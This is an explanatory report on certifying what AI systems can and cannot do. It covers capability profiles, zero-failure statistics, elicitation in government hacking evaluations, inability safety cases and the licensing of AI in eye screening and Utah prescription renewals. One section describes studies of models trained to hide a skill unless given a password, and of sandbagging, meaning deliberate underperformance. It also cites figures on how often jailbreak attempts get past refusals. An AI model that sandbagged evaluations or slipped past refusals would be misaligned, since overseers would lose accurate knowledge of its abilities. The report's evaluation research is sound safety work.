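ADeLe, a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this by rating each test item on several kinds of demand. Experts write a rubric for each kind, with a description and examples of every level. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate thousands of existing benchmark items. The evaluator can compare the ratings with a system's results to find the level of each demand at which the system starts to fail. The language model only applies the experts' rubrics and doesn't judge how well any system performed, so using it to rate tests for language models is less circular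 than it may seem.

Prunty and colleagues used this approach to build capability profiles of six AI systems. They began with 18 basic capabilities, such as planning, understanding other people and different kinds of memory, and wrote rubrics with levels from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated about 19,500 items from existing benchmarks.

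The two models' labels rarely matched on which items needed attention and self-control, or on which needed prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both capabilities. This leaves a gap for anyone buying an agent, which may have to ignore a distracting email or remember to check on a parcel. The other 16 capabilities often occurred together, because an item that is demanding in one way tends to be demanding in others, so the researchers merged them into eight broader dimensions.

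To predict success on an item, Prunty and colleagues subtract each of its demands from the system's ability on that dimension. This gives a gap for each dimension, but the Rasch formula, which converts a gap into a chance of success, takes only one number. Suppose a request has a demand of 2 for language and 4 for planning, and the assistant's ability is 3 on both. The gaps are +1 and −1. If strength in language can make up for weakness in planning, the evaluator can average the gaps to zero, which gives a 50% chance of success. If the largest shortfall decides the outcome, the gap is −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues combine the gaps with a formula that can be set anywhere between these extremes. They chose the setting by testing how well the method recovered the abilities of simulated systems. That test shows the calculation works when its assumptions are true, but it can't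 show that real systems combine their abilities in this way.

The difficulty of the available items limits what a profile can reveal. After the merging, no item reached level 5 on any dimension, and few reached level 4. If a system passes nearly all of them, the test can show that its limits lie above the levels tested, but not where. METR had the same problem when its longest tasks became too short to measure the limits of newer models.

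### From profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to customer service, what their work requires. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job. For each one, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing its five most essential capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. The researchers combined these weights with the systems' profiles to score how suitable each system was for each activity.

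The score ranks systems and activities but doesn't show whether a system is good enough, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work needs. Reading is essential for answering a refund email, but most refund emails are easy to read. The score is also a weighted geometric mean, so a high level in one capability can make up for a low level in another. If two capabilities have equal weight, a system with levels of 16 and 1 scores 4, and so does a system with levels of 4 and 4. Only the second system would suit a job that needs at least 3 of each.

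Prunty and colleagues describe the score as a way to choose promising uses for a trial, much as an employer uses an aptitude test to shortlist applicants who must still complete a probationary period. The score may not distinguish sharply between activities because, judging by the employees' answers, different kinds of work rely on largely the same core capabilities.

The researchers asked about importance because having employees rate the demands of every piece of work would take too long. A shop with a file of old refund requests could have a language model apply the rubrics to them, and the profile would then give an actual chance of success for each request. If the shop also knows the right decisions, it can test the assistant on those requests directly.

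### Testing the task or inferring the result

Direct testing doesn't require a theory of what makes tasks difficult. If the assistant handles 99 randomly drawn refund requests without a mistake, the shop can certify with 95% confidence that it is at least 97% reliable on such requests. This result doesn't extend to warranty claims, and the shop would need another 99 trials without a mistake to certify the same reliability for those.

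Task difficulty can be used to predict an assistant's success on warranty claims from its results on refund requests, but the prediction's errors are harder to bound. Suppose the predicted success rate is 99%, but the warranty claims are equally likely to be two points harder or two points easier than predicted, on a log-odds scale. The expected failure rate is then 3.5% instead of 1%. Testing the assistant on more refund requests wouldn't reduce this error, because the uncertainty is about how difficult the warranty claims are. If the predicted success rate were 50%, errors in the two directions would cancel out, which is one reason this kind of inference suits research comparisons better than certificates.

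The two approaches work well together when there are many tasks. Certifying an assistant at 99% on each of 100 office tasks, with a correction for lucky passes, took 757 clean trials per task and 75,700 in all. If a capability profile ruled out 60 of the tasks before testing began, the correction would have to cover only the other 40, and each would need 666 clean trials, for a total of 26,640. A bad profile might exclude tasks that the assistant could have done, but it wouldn't weaken the certificates for the remaining tasks, as long as nobody used the test results to choose which tasks to keep.

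A certifier could also test the predictions themselves. Suppose a profile lists several hundred tasks as suitable for the assistant. The certifier draws 31 of them at random and runs 99 trials on each. If all 3,069 trials succeed, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that the assistant is at least 97% reliable on at least 90% of the listed tasks, including untested ones. The certifier still wouldn't know which tasks, if any, fall short of 97%. Even an assistant with 99.9% reliability on every task would have only a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure, so a practical plan would allow some failures and run more trials.

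Direct testing soon becomes impractical for very long work. A 99% certificate for month-long projects would require at least 299 different projects, and timing one person on each would take about 25 years of working time. Predicting success at that length therefore requires extrapolating from shorter tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay the same beyond the 30 hours that the January collection covers.

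## Can anyone certify that a system cannot do a task?

A safety evaluator sometimes has to show that a system will fail at a task. For example, before a developer releases a language model, a government may want evidence that the model can't break into a company's computer network. The refund test seems easy to reverse for this purpose. The evaluator would give the model many attempts, count the successes and hope for none.

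The zero-failure rule also works with the outcomes swapped. If a model fails all 299 attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a 1% chance may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. With 300 independent attempts, he would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also covers only the evaluator's way of attempting the task. Suppose a model counts as able to do a task if it would reliably succeed under some set of conditions. Showing that it is able then takes one such set, but showing that it is unable means ruling out every prompt, tool and method that anyone might try. No number of failures can do that, though a single success is enough to refute the claim. Careless testing is also more dangerous when the claim is that a model cannot do something. An evaluator who writes a poor prompt for the refund assistant will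 underrate it, and the shop will lose some savings. The same mistake in a hacking test could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

After a run of failures, an evaluator could make any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not do the task in this test | An accurate record of the test | A mistake in the record |
| Nobody could get it to do the task with a stated amount of effort | Many failures after a thorough attempt to bring the skill out | A success by someone who spent no more than that |
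| It cannot do the task at all | A proof that covers every possible input | Any success |

Press reports can say that a system cannot do a task when a test showed only that it did not. The Decoder covered a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the network) anyone can download. One heading read "Kimi K3 can't crack the hardest exploit levels", but the result was that K3 had not reached those levels on the 41 flaws tested, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worded its April 2026 result on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview more carefully. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute called the model "at least capable" of attacking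 small, weakly defended company networks by itself. That wording sets a lower limit on the model's ability, which a test can support much more easily than an upper limit.

### What elicitation includes and how much it adds

An evaluator who claims that nobody could succeed with a stated amount of effort has to make that effort. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the most demanding standard of elicitation. Evaluators try many prompts, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work as an agent, and train it further on examples of the task. They repeat this on a practice set until they see no more avoidable failures and extra work brings little improvement. Less elicitation is enough if the concern is an unskilled attacker, who couldn't do most of this.

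These methods were already known to be cheap and effective in 2023, when Davidson and colleagues reviewed them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The review expressed each method's gain as the increase in training compute that would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

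Even trying again is a form of elicitation, since GPT-6 Astra repaired certain *CWE-bench* projects in only some of its four attempts. More computing time per attempt can also help. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it might have done better with more computing time. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes about 18% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

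Further training can add far more. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how Kimi models did when their developer, Moonshot, tested them in-house on exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the items. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot explains on its Kimi site, and one version of it solved 90.5%.

Harding and Sharadin might disagree with *The Master Key Hypothesis* about whether K3 had the skill all along, but a safety evaluator doesn't need to settle that. K3's weights were public, so anyone with enough computing power could have trained it further. A certificate that K3 can't exploit software flaws would therefore have to state how much further training it allows for.

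### Models trained to hide a skill

Evaluators normally can't check whether their elicitation was good enough, because they don't know what the model can do. To avoid this problem, some researchers train a model with a known skill to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Testers without the password then try to restore the skill, and the researchers know what score a full recovery would reach.

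In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), further training worked well for recovering hidden skills, but the evidence is narrow. The experiment used ten models, one team of testers, and benchmarks with clear right answers. All the models with hidden skills came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B. The paper offers no statistical guarantees, and even ten recoveries out of ten would show with 95% confidence only that the method works at least 74% of the time on models made this way. It also warns that a skill may be easier to recover from these models than from one that sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose.

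### The structure of an inability argument

An evaluator also needs an argument that connects failed attempts to a decision. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case, and Britain's nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Like a certificate, a safety case therefore applies only under specified operating conditions. Engineers keep it up to date until they retire the system.

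An inability argument is the kind of safety case that claims a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it attempted to, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts it. The argument doesn't rely on refusals or other safeguards. Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, consider it the simplest and best understood argument available. Their template applies it to hacking in four steps:

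1. Choose the easiest ways in which the model could enable serious harm. In the template's example, the model helps someone without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
2. Find proxy tasks that evaluators can run safely. The template uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Evaluators set a threshold at the score an apprentice would reach.
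3. Run the model on the proxy tasks with adequate elicitation, either alone or working with people.
4. Keep the threshold low enough to leave a margin, so that a better technique discovered later wouldn't make the model dangerous.

If the model stays below the threshold, the evaluator concludes that it can't give the novice this much help. If the model can't enable the easiest attack, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.

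### Where each step can fail

To conclude that a model will fail at hard attacks because it fails at easy ones is to assume that models and people find the same things difficult. Models' skills are too uneven to rely on that assumption. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that in its tests the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while its success rate at evasion was 52%, up from 51%. Experts who list easy attacks with human attackers in mind could miss one that is easy only for a model.

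It could also miss attacks that governments keep secret or that nobody has invented yet. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor the model after release and take it offline if necessary. They concede that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product and can't effectively withdraw a model whose weights are public.

Proxy tasks are most convincing when they are easier than the real attack, since a model that fails the easier task would probably fail the attack too. But a developer in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Setting the threshold also requires evidence of how well real novices and apprentices do on the tasks, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. A model with middling scores on several tasks can still have a dangerous combination of skills.

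Elicitation is hard to verify from outside. Other people may keep their best techniques secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws for training a model. Independent evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements weren't misleading (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Such answers are useful evidence, but their reliability depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge of its own model.

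These weaknesses add up. The template treats each of its claims as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose the conclusion depends on six claims: that the evaluators chose the right attacks, proxy tasks, thresholds and kinds of test, ran the tests correctly, and brought out the model's full ability. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all six are true is only 74%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 70%.

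### How quickly a margin can disappear

The margin in the last step has to allow for better techniques, and some developers may hope it will also cover the next model. The AI Security Institute's experience with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, suggests that a margin can disappear quickly. The Institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the network, which follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in.

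GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy cyber range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these newer models then succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's head, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

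The test conditions favored the models. The Institute had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't show that anyone could break into a real company with the public version. But favorable conditions make a failure more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed with its safeguards off, so the safeguards can't explain its failure.

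A developer could have made a reasonable inability argument from those failures, and it might still hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not have predicted what later models could do. Part of the problem is that the score counts only complete successes. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps but finished only three attempts in ten, so a margin based on steps completed would give more warning.

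More attempts wouldn't have solved this problem. 299 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $50,000 and would set a limit on the success rate for only one model on one network.

### Removing a skill before release

A developer can also try to make a model incapable of a task instead of showing that it already is. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to release the weights and didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. The 90.5% score came from a version trained with that material, and the released model scored 81%.

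The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of them, probably because exploiting a flaw depends mostly on understanding and writing code, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on the missing material. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model lacks a skill just because its developer left out the obvious training material, and they have to test the model that people will be able to use.

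A certificate of inability that took all this into account might read as follows, with invented figures:

> With its safeguards switched off, release 3.1 succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts to take control of networks built to the attached design (95% confidence). Each attempt may use any public software tool and up to $500 of computing time. Before testing, the evaluators spent $20,000 on training the release further to improve its results. This certificate lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone publishes a better elicitation method.

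The expiry has a different purpose here than in the refund certificate, which should remain true if nobody changes the refund assistant, its tools or its work. This certificate can become false even if the model stays the same, because someone may learn how to get better performance from it.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

Some developers now add protections when they can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that it has one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model was capable enough to require them.

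OpenAI used similar wording in 2026 about Astra, which it had not yet released. After preliminary tests, it wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Under its safety framework, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" level. The AI Security Institute later concluded that the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

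This approach works like the hypothesis test for an ability certificate, except that it starts by assuming the model is dangerous. This makes poor elicitation less likely to cause false reassurance, provided the developer doesn't treat a few failures in a weak test as ruling out the ability.

"Cannot rule out" is vague, however. It could describe a 2% suspicion or a 90% one, and a developer that never defines what would rule a capability out can use the phrase whenever it likes. As models improve, the phrase may also come to fit nearly all of them, and it would then no longer help anyone decide which ones need the most protection. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra is more informative when it states that the capabilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This statement is compatible with the model's success on Zero Energy because it describes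 only the results of Irregular's own tests.

A developer that can't argue that a system is unable to do a task has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore can't rely on refusals alone, and it also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers risky.

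### What a proof can cover

Only a proof can cover inputs that nobody has thought of, and researchers have produced such proofs for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and has 300 internal units. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one at a time, so the method eliminates large groups together.

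Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft, within set ranges of distance and speed, is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. Some of their other checks ran out of time, even on networks this small. More recently, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers had learned only to pick the largest of a few numbers.

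Kimi K3, by comparison, has nearly three trillion adjustable numbers. A model that recognises 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. The other obstacle is the missing specification, which more computing power wouldn't supply. In the drone network, "the way is clear" is one of five possible outputs. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a text that would help a novice build a weapon, so it isn't clear what a proof would have to rule out.

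Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a method that gives a weaker guarantee but works on full-sized language models. They treat a conversation as a system that a person steers with messages, and ask which outcomes the person can reach. The outcome has to be measurable, such as how formal the model's writing is. The evaluator divides the scale into Q bands, runs J conversations with randomly drawn messages and records which bands they reach. The number of conversations must satisfy

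J ≥ max(Q, ln(δ/Q) / ln(1 − ε))

where δ is the accepted chance of missing a band that random conversations reach with a probability of at least ε. With ten bands, a δ of 5% and an ε of 1%, the evaluator needs 528 conversations. With one band she needs 299, the same number as for a 99% certificate without failures, because the reasoning is the same.

Amo Alonso and Pavone gave Gemma3-4B, a small model, up to five rounds of feedback on the formality of its writing. They found that the feedback could reliably produce levels of formality covering barely half the scale. They describe the remaining levels as certified unreachable, with a δ of 5%, and suggest that regulators could adopt such certificates because the certificates don't depend on any particular distribution of prompts.

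Both claims are too strong. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the messages, and the method can easily miss a rare outcome. If one random conversation in a million produced a harmful answer, a sample of 528 would have about a 0.05% chance of including one, but an attacker could search for it deliberately. The experiment also counted a level as controllable only if feedback could produce it from at least 90% of starting prompts. That standard suits a customer who wants a model to write formally whenever she asks. But a safety evaluator would need to know that no starting prompt can lead to a harmful outcome, and an outcome that fails the 90% standard could still be reachable from most starting prompts.

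## How have regulators licensed AI systems for single tasks?

Regulators who let AI systems act alone have had to rely on tests of narrow tasks, because they lack proofs of how a system will behave. In an early example from medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in April 2018 authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in twelve months.

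### Two thresholds for an eye test

A screening device's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease that it clears. A device that referred everybody would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, so IDx-DR had to meet a threshold for each. The researchers set these before the trial, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

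Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites. Office staff took the photographs after brief training, as they would in normal use. An independent reading centre determined who had more than mild retinopathy, using more detailed images taken by specialist photographers. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). It gave a result for about 96% of patients.

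Both observed rates passed their thresholds. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, these counts support a sensitivity of at least about 83% and a specificity of at least about 87%, each with 95% confidence. The trial was therefore large enough to show that the true specificity was above its threshold, but not large enough to show the same for sensitivity.

How often a referral is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Nearly a quarter of the trial's patients had the disease, so 173 of its 238 referrals (73%) were correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients had it, a device with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in about 30% of its referrals. That may still be acceptable, since an unnecessary visit to a specialist does much less harm than untreated retinopathy.

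### Intended use and operating domains

The FDA authorises a device for an *intended use*, which is the purpose the manufacturer may market it for. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics must use it with one model of camera. The FDA also named patients who should not rely on it, including pregnant women, whose retinopathy can progress quickly, and people with persistent vision loss. These limits correspond to the task population and operating conditions in a certificate. To market the device for another eye disease, a manufacturer generally has to submit new evidence to the FDA. The limits restrict manufacturers more than doctors, because American doctors may use an authorised device for other purposes on their own judgement.

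Engineers of automated cars have a similar idea, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which they designed a system to work, such as certain kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In 2023 California permitted Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, which lets a driver look away from the road, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. The permit ruled out city streets, construction zones and heavy rain. A car can leave its domain mid-journey, so the system has to detect changes such as the start of heavy rain and hand control back to the driver. A system that renews prescriptions has the same problem when a patient making a routine request has just become pregnant.

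### What Utah allows

In the US, renewing a prescription normally takes a licensed prescriber. Since January 2026, Utah has let Doctronic's AI system handle much of the renewal process. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules against the company for twelve months, with one possible extension, as long as it keeps to the agreement. The state expressly declines to endorse or approve the technology, so Doctronic has permission to attempt the task under supervision but no certification that its system can do it.

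The system first has the patient's identity verified. It then reads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label, and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, whether she has side effects, allergies or new medical problems, and whether she takes other medicines that might interact with it. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it can authorise a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

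Cases go to a physician when the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when the information conflicts, or when the request falls outside the guidelines. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician.

Utah has a second agreement, with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions only for psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce, which oversees the state's AI office, describes this agreement as narrower and more specialised.

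| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 common ones, for conditions from asthma to hypertension | Maintenance psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants |
| Forbidden | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, controlled substances | The same, and also benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
| A person takes over | Conflicting or complex information, safety concerns, a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, a request from the patient |
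| First stage | A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician checks the first 250 requests in the same way |
| Second stage | Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards |
| Third stage | Monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals | Monthly review of a random sample |
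| Agreement needed to advance | No figure given | Over 98% in the first stage, over 99% in the second |

Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with its system, but its contract with the state doesn't specify what rate would count as failing. The state can therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results, whereas IDx-DR's researchers had to decide beforehand.

Published accounts of Doctronic's stages also differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, but under the agreement they would review the first 250 patients overall. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviews. The difference matters most for small, risky classes. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, the agreement's 250 reviews would include about ten. Even if physicians agreed with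 all ten, that would only support a claim of at least 74% agreement on blood thinners.

### What 246 out of 250 can show

Legion's rule requires agreement on "over 98%" of 250 requests, which means at least 246, since 245 would be exactly 98%. A system that scores 246 has an observed agreement rate of 98.4%, but we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is at least about 96.4%. In the second stage, Legion needs at least 991 agreements out of 1,000, which raises that lower bound to about 98.4%.

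So the rule applies its thresholds to the observed rate, without any margin for luck. If requests are independent, a system with a given true rate of agreement has these chances of passing:

| True agreement rate | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

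The first stage is a weak filter because a system with a true rate of 98% passes it 44% of the time, even though the requirement is more than 98%. The second stage would stop nearly all such systems.

In the second stage, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the pharmacy has received them. At a 98% agreement rate, the physician would disagree with about 20 of the stage's 1,000 decisions, and patients may already have taken some of the drugs by the time she reviewed them. The stricter test protects later patients but puts the thousand patients in it at some risk. Utah could reduce that risk by reviewing more requests before the prescriptions go out.

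Alternatively, Utah could keep the numbers of requests and demand stronger results. To show more than 98% agreement with 95% confidence, Legion would need at least 249 agreements out of 250. To show more than 99%, it would need at least 996 out of 1,000. But a system with a true agreement rate of 99.5% would then have only a 28% chance of passing both stages, compared with 96% under the present rule, so Utah would also need a longer test.

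The third stage is instead meant to detect problems that arise later. Suppose Doctronic's system handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians review 50 of them. If the disagreement rate rose to 3%, the month's sample would still have a 22% chance of containing no disagreements. A single dangerous renewal would have only a 5% to 10% chance of being sampled, so Utah will depend heavily on pharmacists, patients and complaints to find rare errors.

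### Agreement with a physician is not correctness

The thresholds also measure how often physicians agree with the system, rather than how often it is correct. If a physician wrongly objects to 3% of correct renewals, a system that never made a mistake would have an agreement rate of 97%. It would have a 13% chance of passing Legion's first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. A system that approved everything would get a perfect score from a careless physician who did the same.

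Agreement can also be high because most cases are easy. If 98.5% of the requests that reach the system deserve a renewal, a program that renewed all of them would agree with a careful physician 98.5% of the time and would probably pass the first stage, but it would be wrong about every patient who needed to stop taking the drug. Separate figures for renewals and refusals, like sensitivity and specificity for an eye test, are therefore more useful than one overall rate. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report them separately.

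The physician may also be judging from incomplete information. In the Doctronic pilot she sees what the AI system has gathered, and if it didn't ask about a new medicine, she and the system could both approve a dangerous renewal. The reading centre in the IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by working from its own, better images. Utah could do something similar for a sample of patients by having a physician interview them and decide before seeing the system's recommendation. It could also follow patients to see whether they came to harm, though serious harm should be rare enough that this would need many more than 1,250 patients.

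### Doctronic's first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence came from 500 urgent-care consultations. The company reported in its proposal that its system chose the same top diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of them and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Department of Commerce had also cited agreement in more than 99% of cases. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should continue a drug taken for years.

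In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

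If those percentages apply to all the cases, the physicians agreed with the system about 85% of the time, and would have agreed about 74% of the time with a program that renewed everything. So the system was distinguishing between cases to some extent, but less well than the 91% figure suggests.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure favours the system because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The second physicians upheld about a third of the objections. If the objections were just random differences between physicians, and each physician objected to 9% of renewals, the second physicians would have upheld only about a tenth, so at least some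 of the objections probably reflected real problems with the case.

Neither 91% nor 97% would satisfy Legion's first-stage rule. Utah is less concerned about the result. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the licensing board, state officials reported that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If physicians disagree with each other that often, Legion's thresholds may be unreachable for any system. That would be a reason to change the measure, for example by having a panel settle each disputed case.

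The published summary gives percentages without the number of cases behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate a proper margin of error. If there had been 250 cases, physicians would have approved about 164 of 180 recommended renewals, which would support a claim of roughly 87% agreement. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

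About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, though it noted that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. Physicians were approving every renewal at that stage, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the system and the physicians together and can't show what would have happened without the physicians.

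### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the prescriber must check for side effects and interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

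The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a licensed physician was approving every renewal and that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch. Officials invited the board to look at the results with them and help assess future proposals.

The reply addresses the worry about patients in the first stage, when a physician still made the decisions. It is a weaker answer to the board's main concern, which was what happens once the physician is less involved. The officials promised that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage, but they didn't define the term. If they had announced a numerical threshold before the results came in, the board could have accepted or disputed it.

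Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, is more sympathetic to the pilot. Many patients struggle to see a physician, renewal requests add unpaid work to physicians' days, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change from year to year. She still criticised the thin evidence from before the launch and the lack of any plan to evaluate the pilot independently or publish the results. The state has since acted on the last two points. Mello also worried that patients would lose an opportunity for preventive care, since physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring people in for a check-up.

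### One task turns into several

In May, Utah examined whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test, new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also concedes that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

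The Office still advised against making the record compulsory. Its strongest argument is that pharmacists and physicians ordinarily have no more information when they renew prescriptions. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone, and telehealth physicians often renew prescriptions for people they have never met. A strict requirement would also exclude many patients the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

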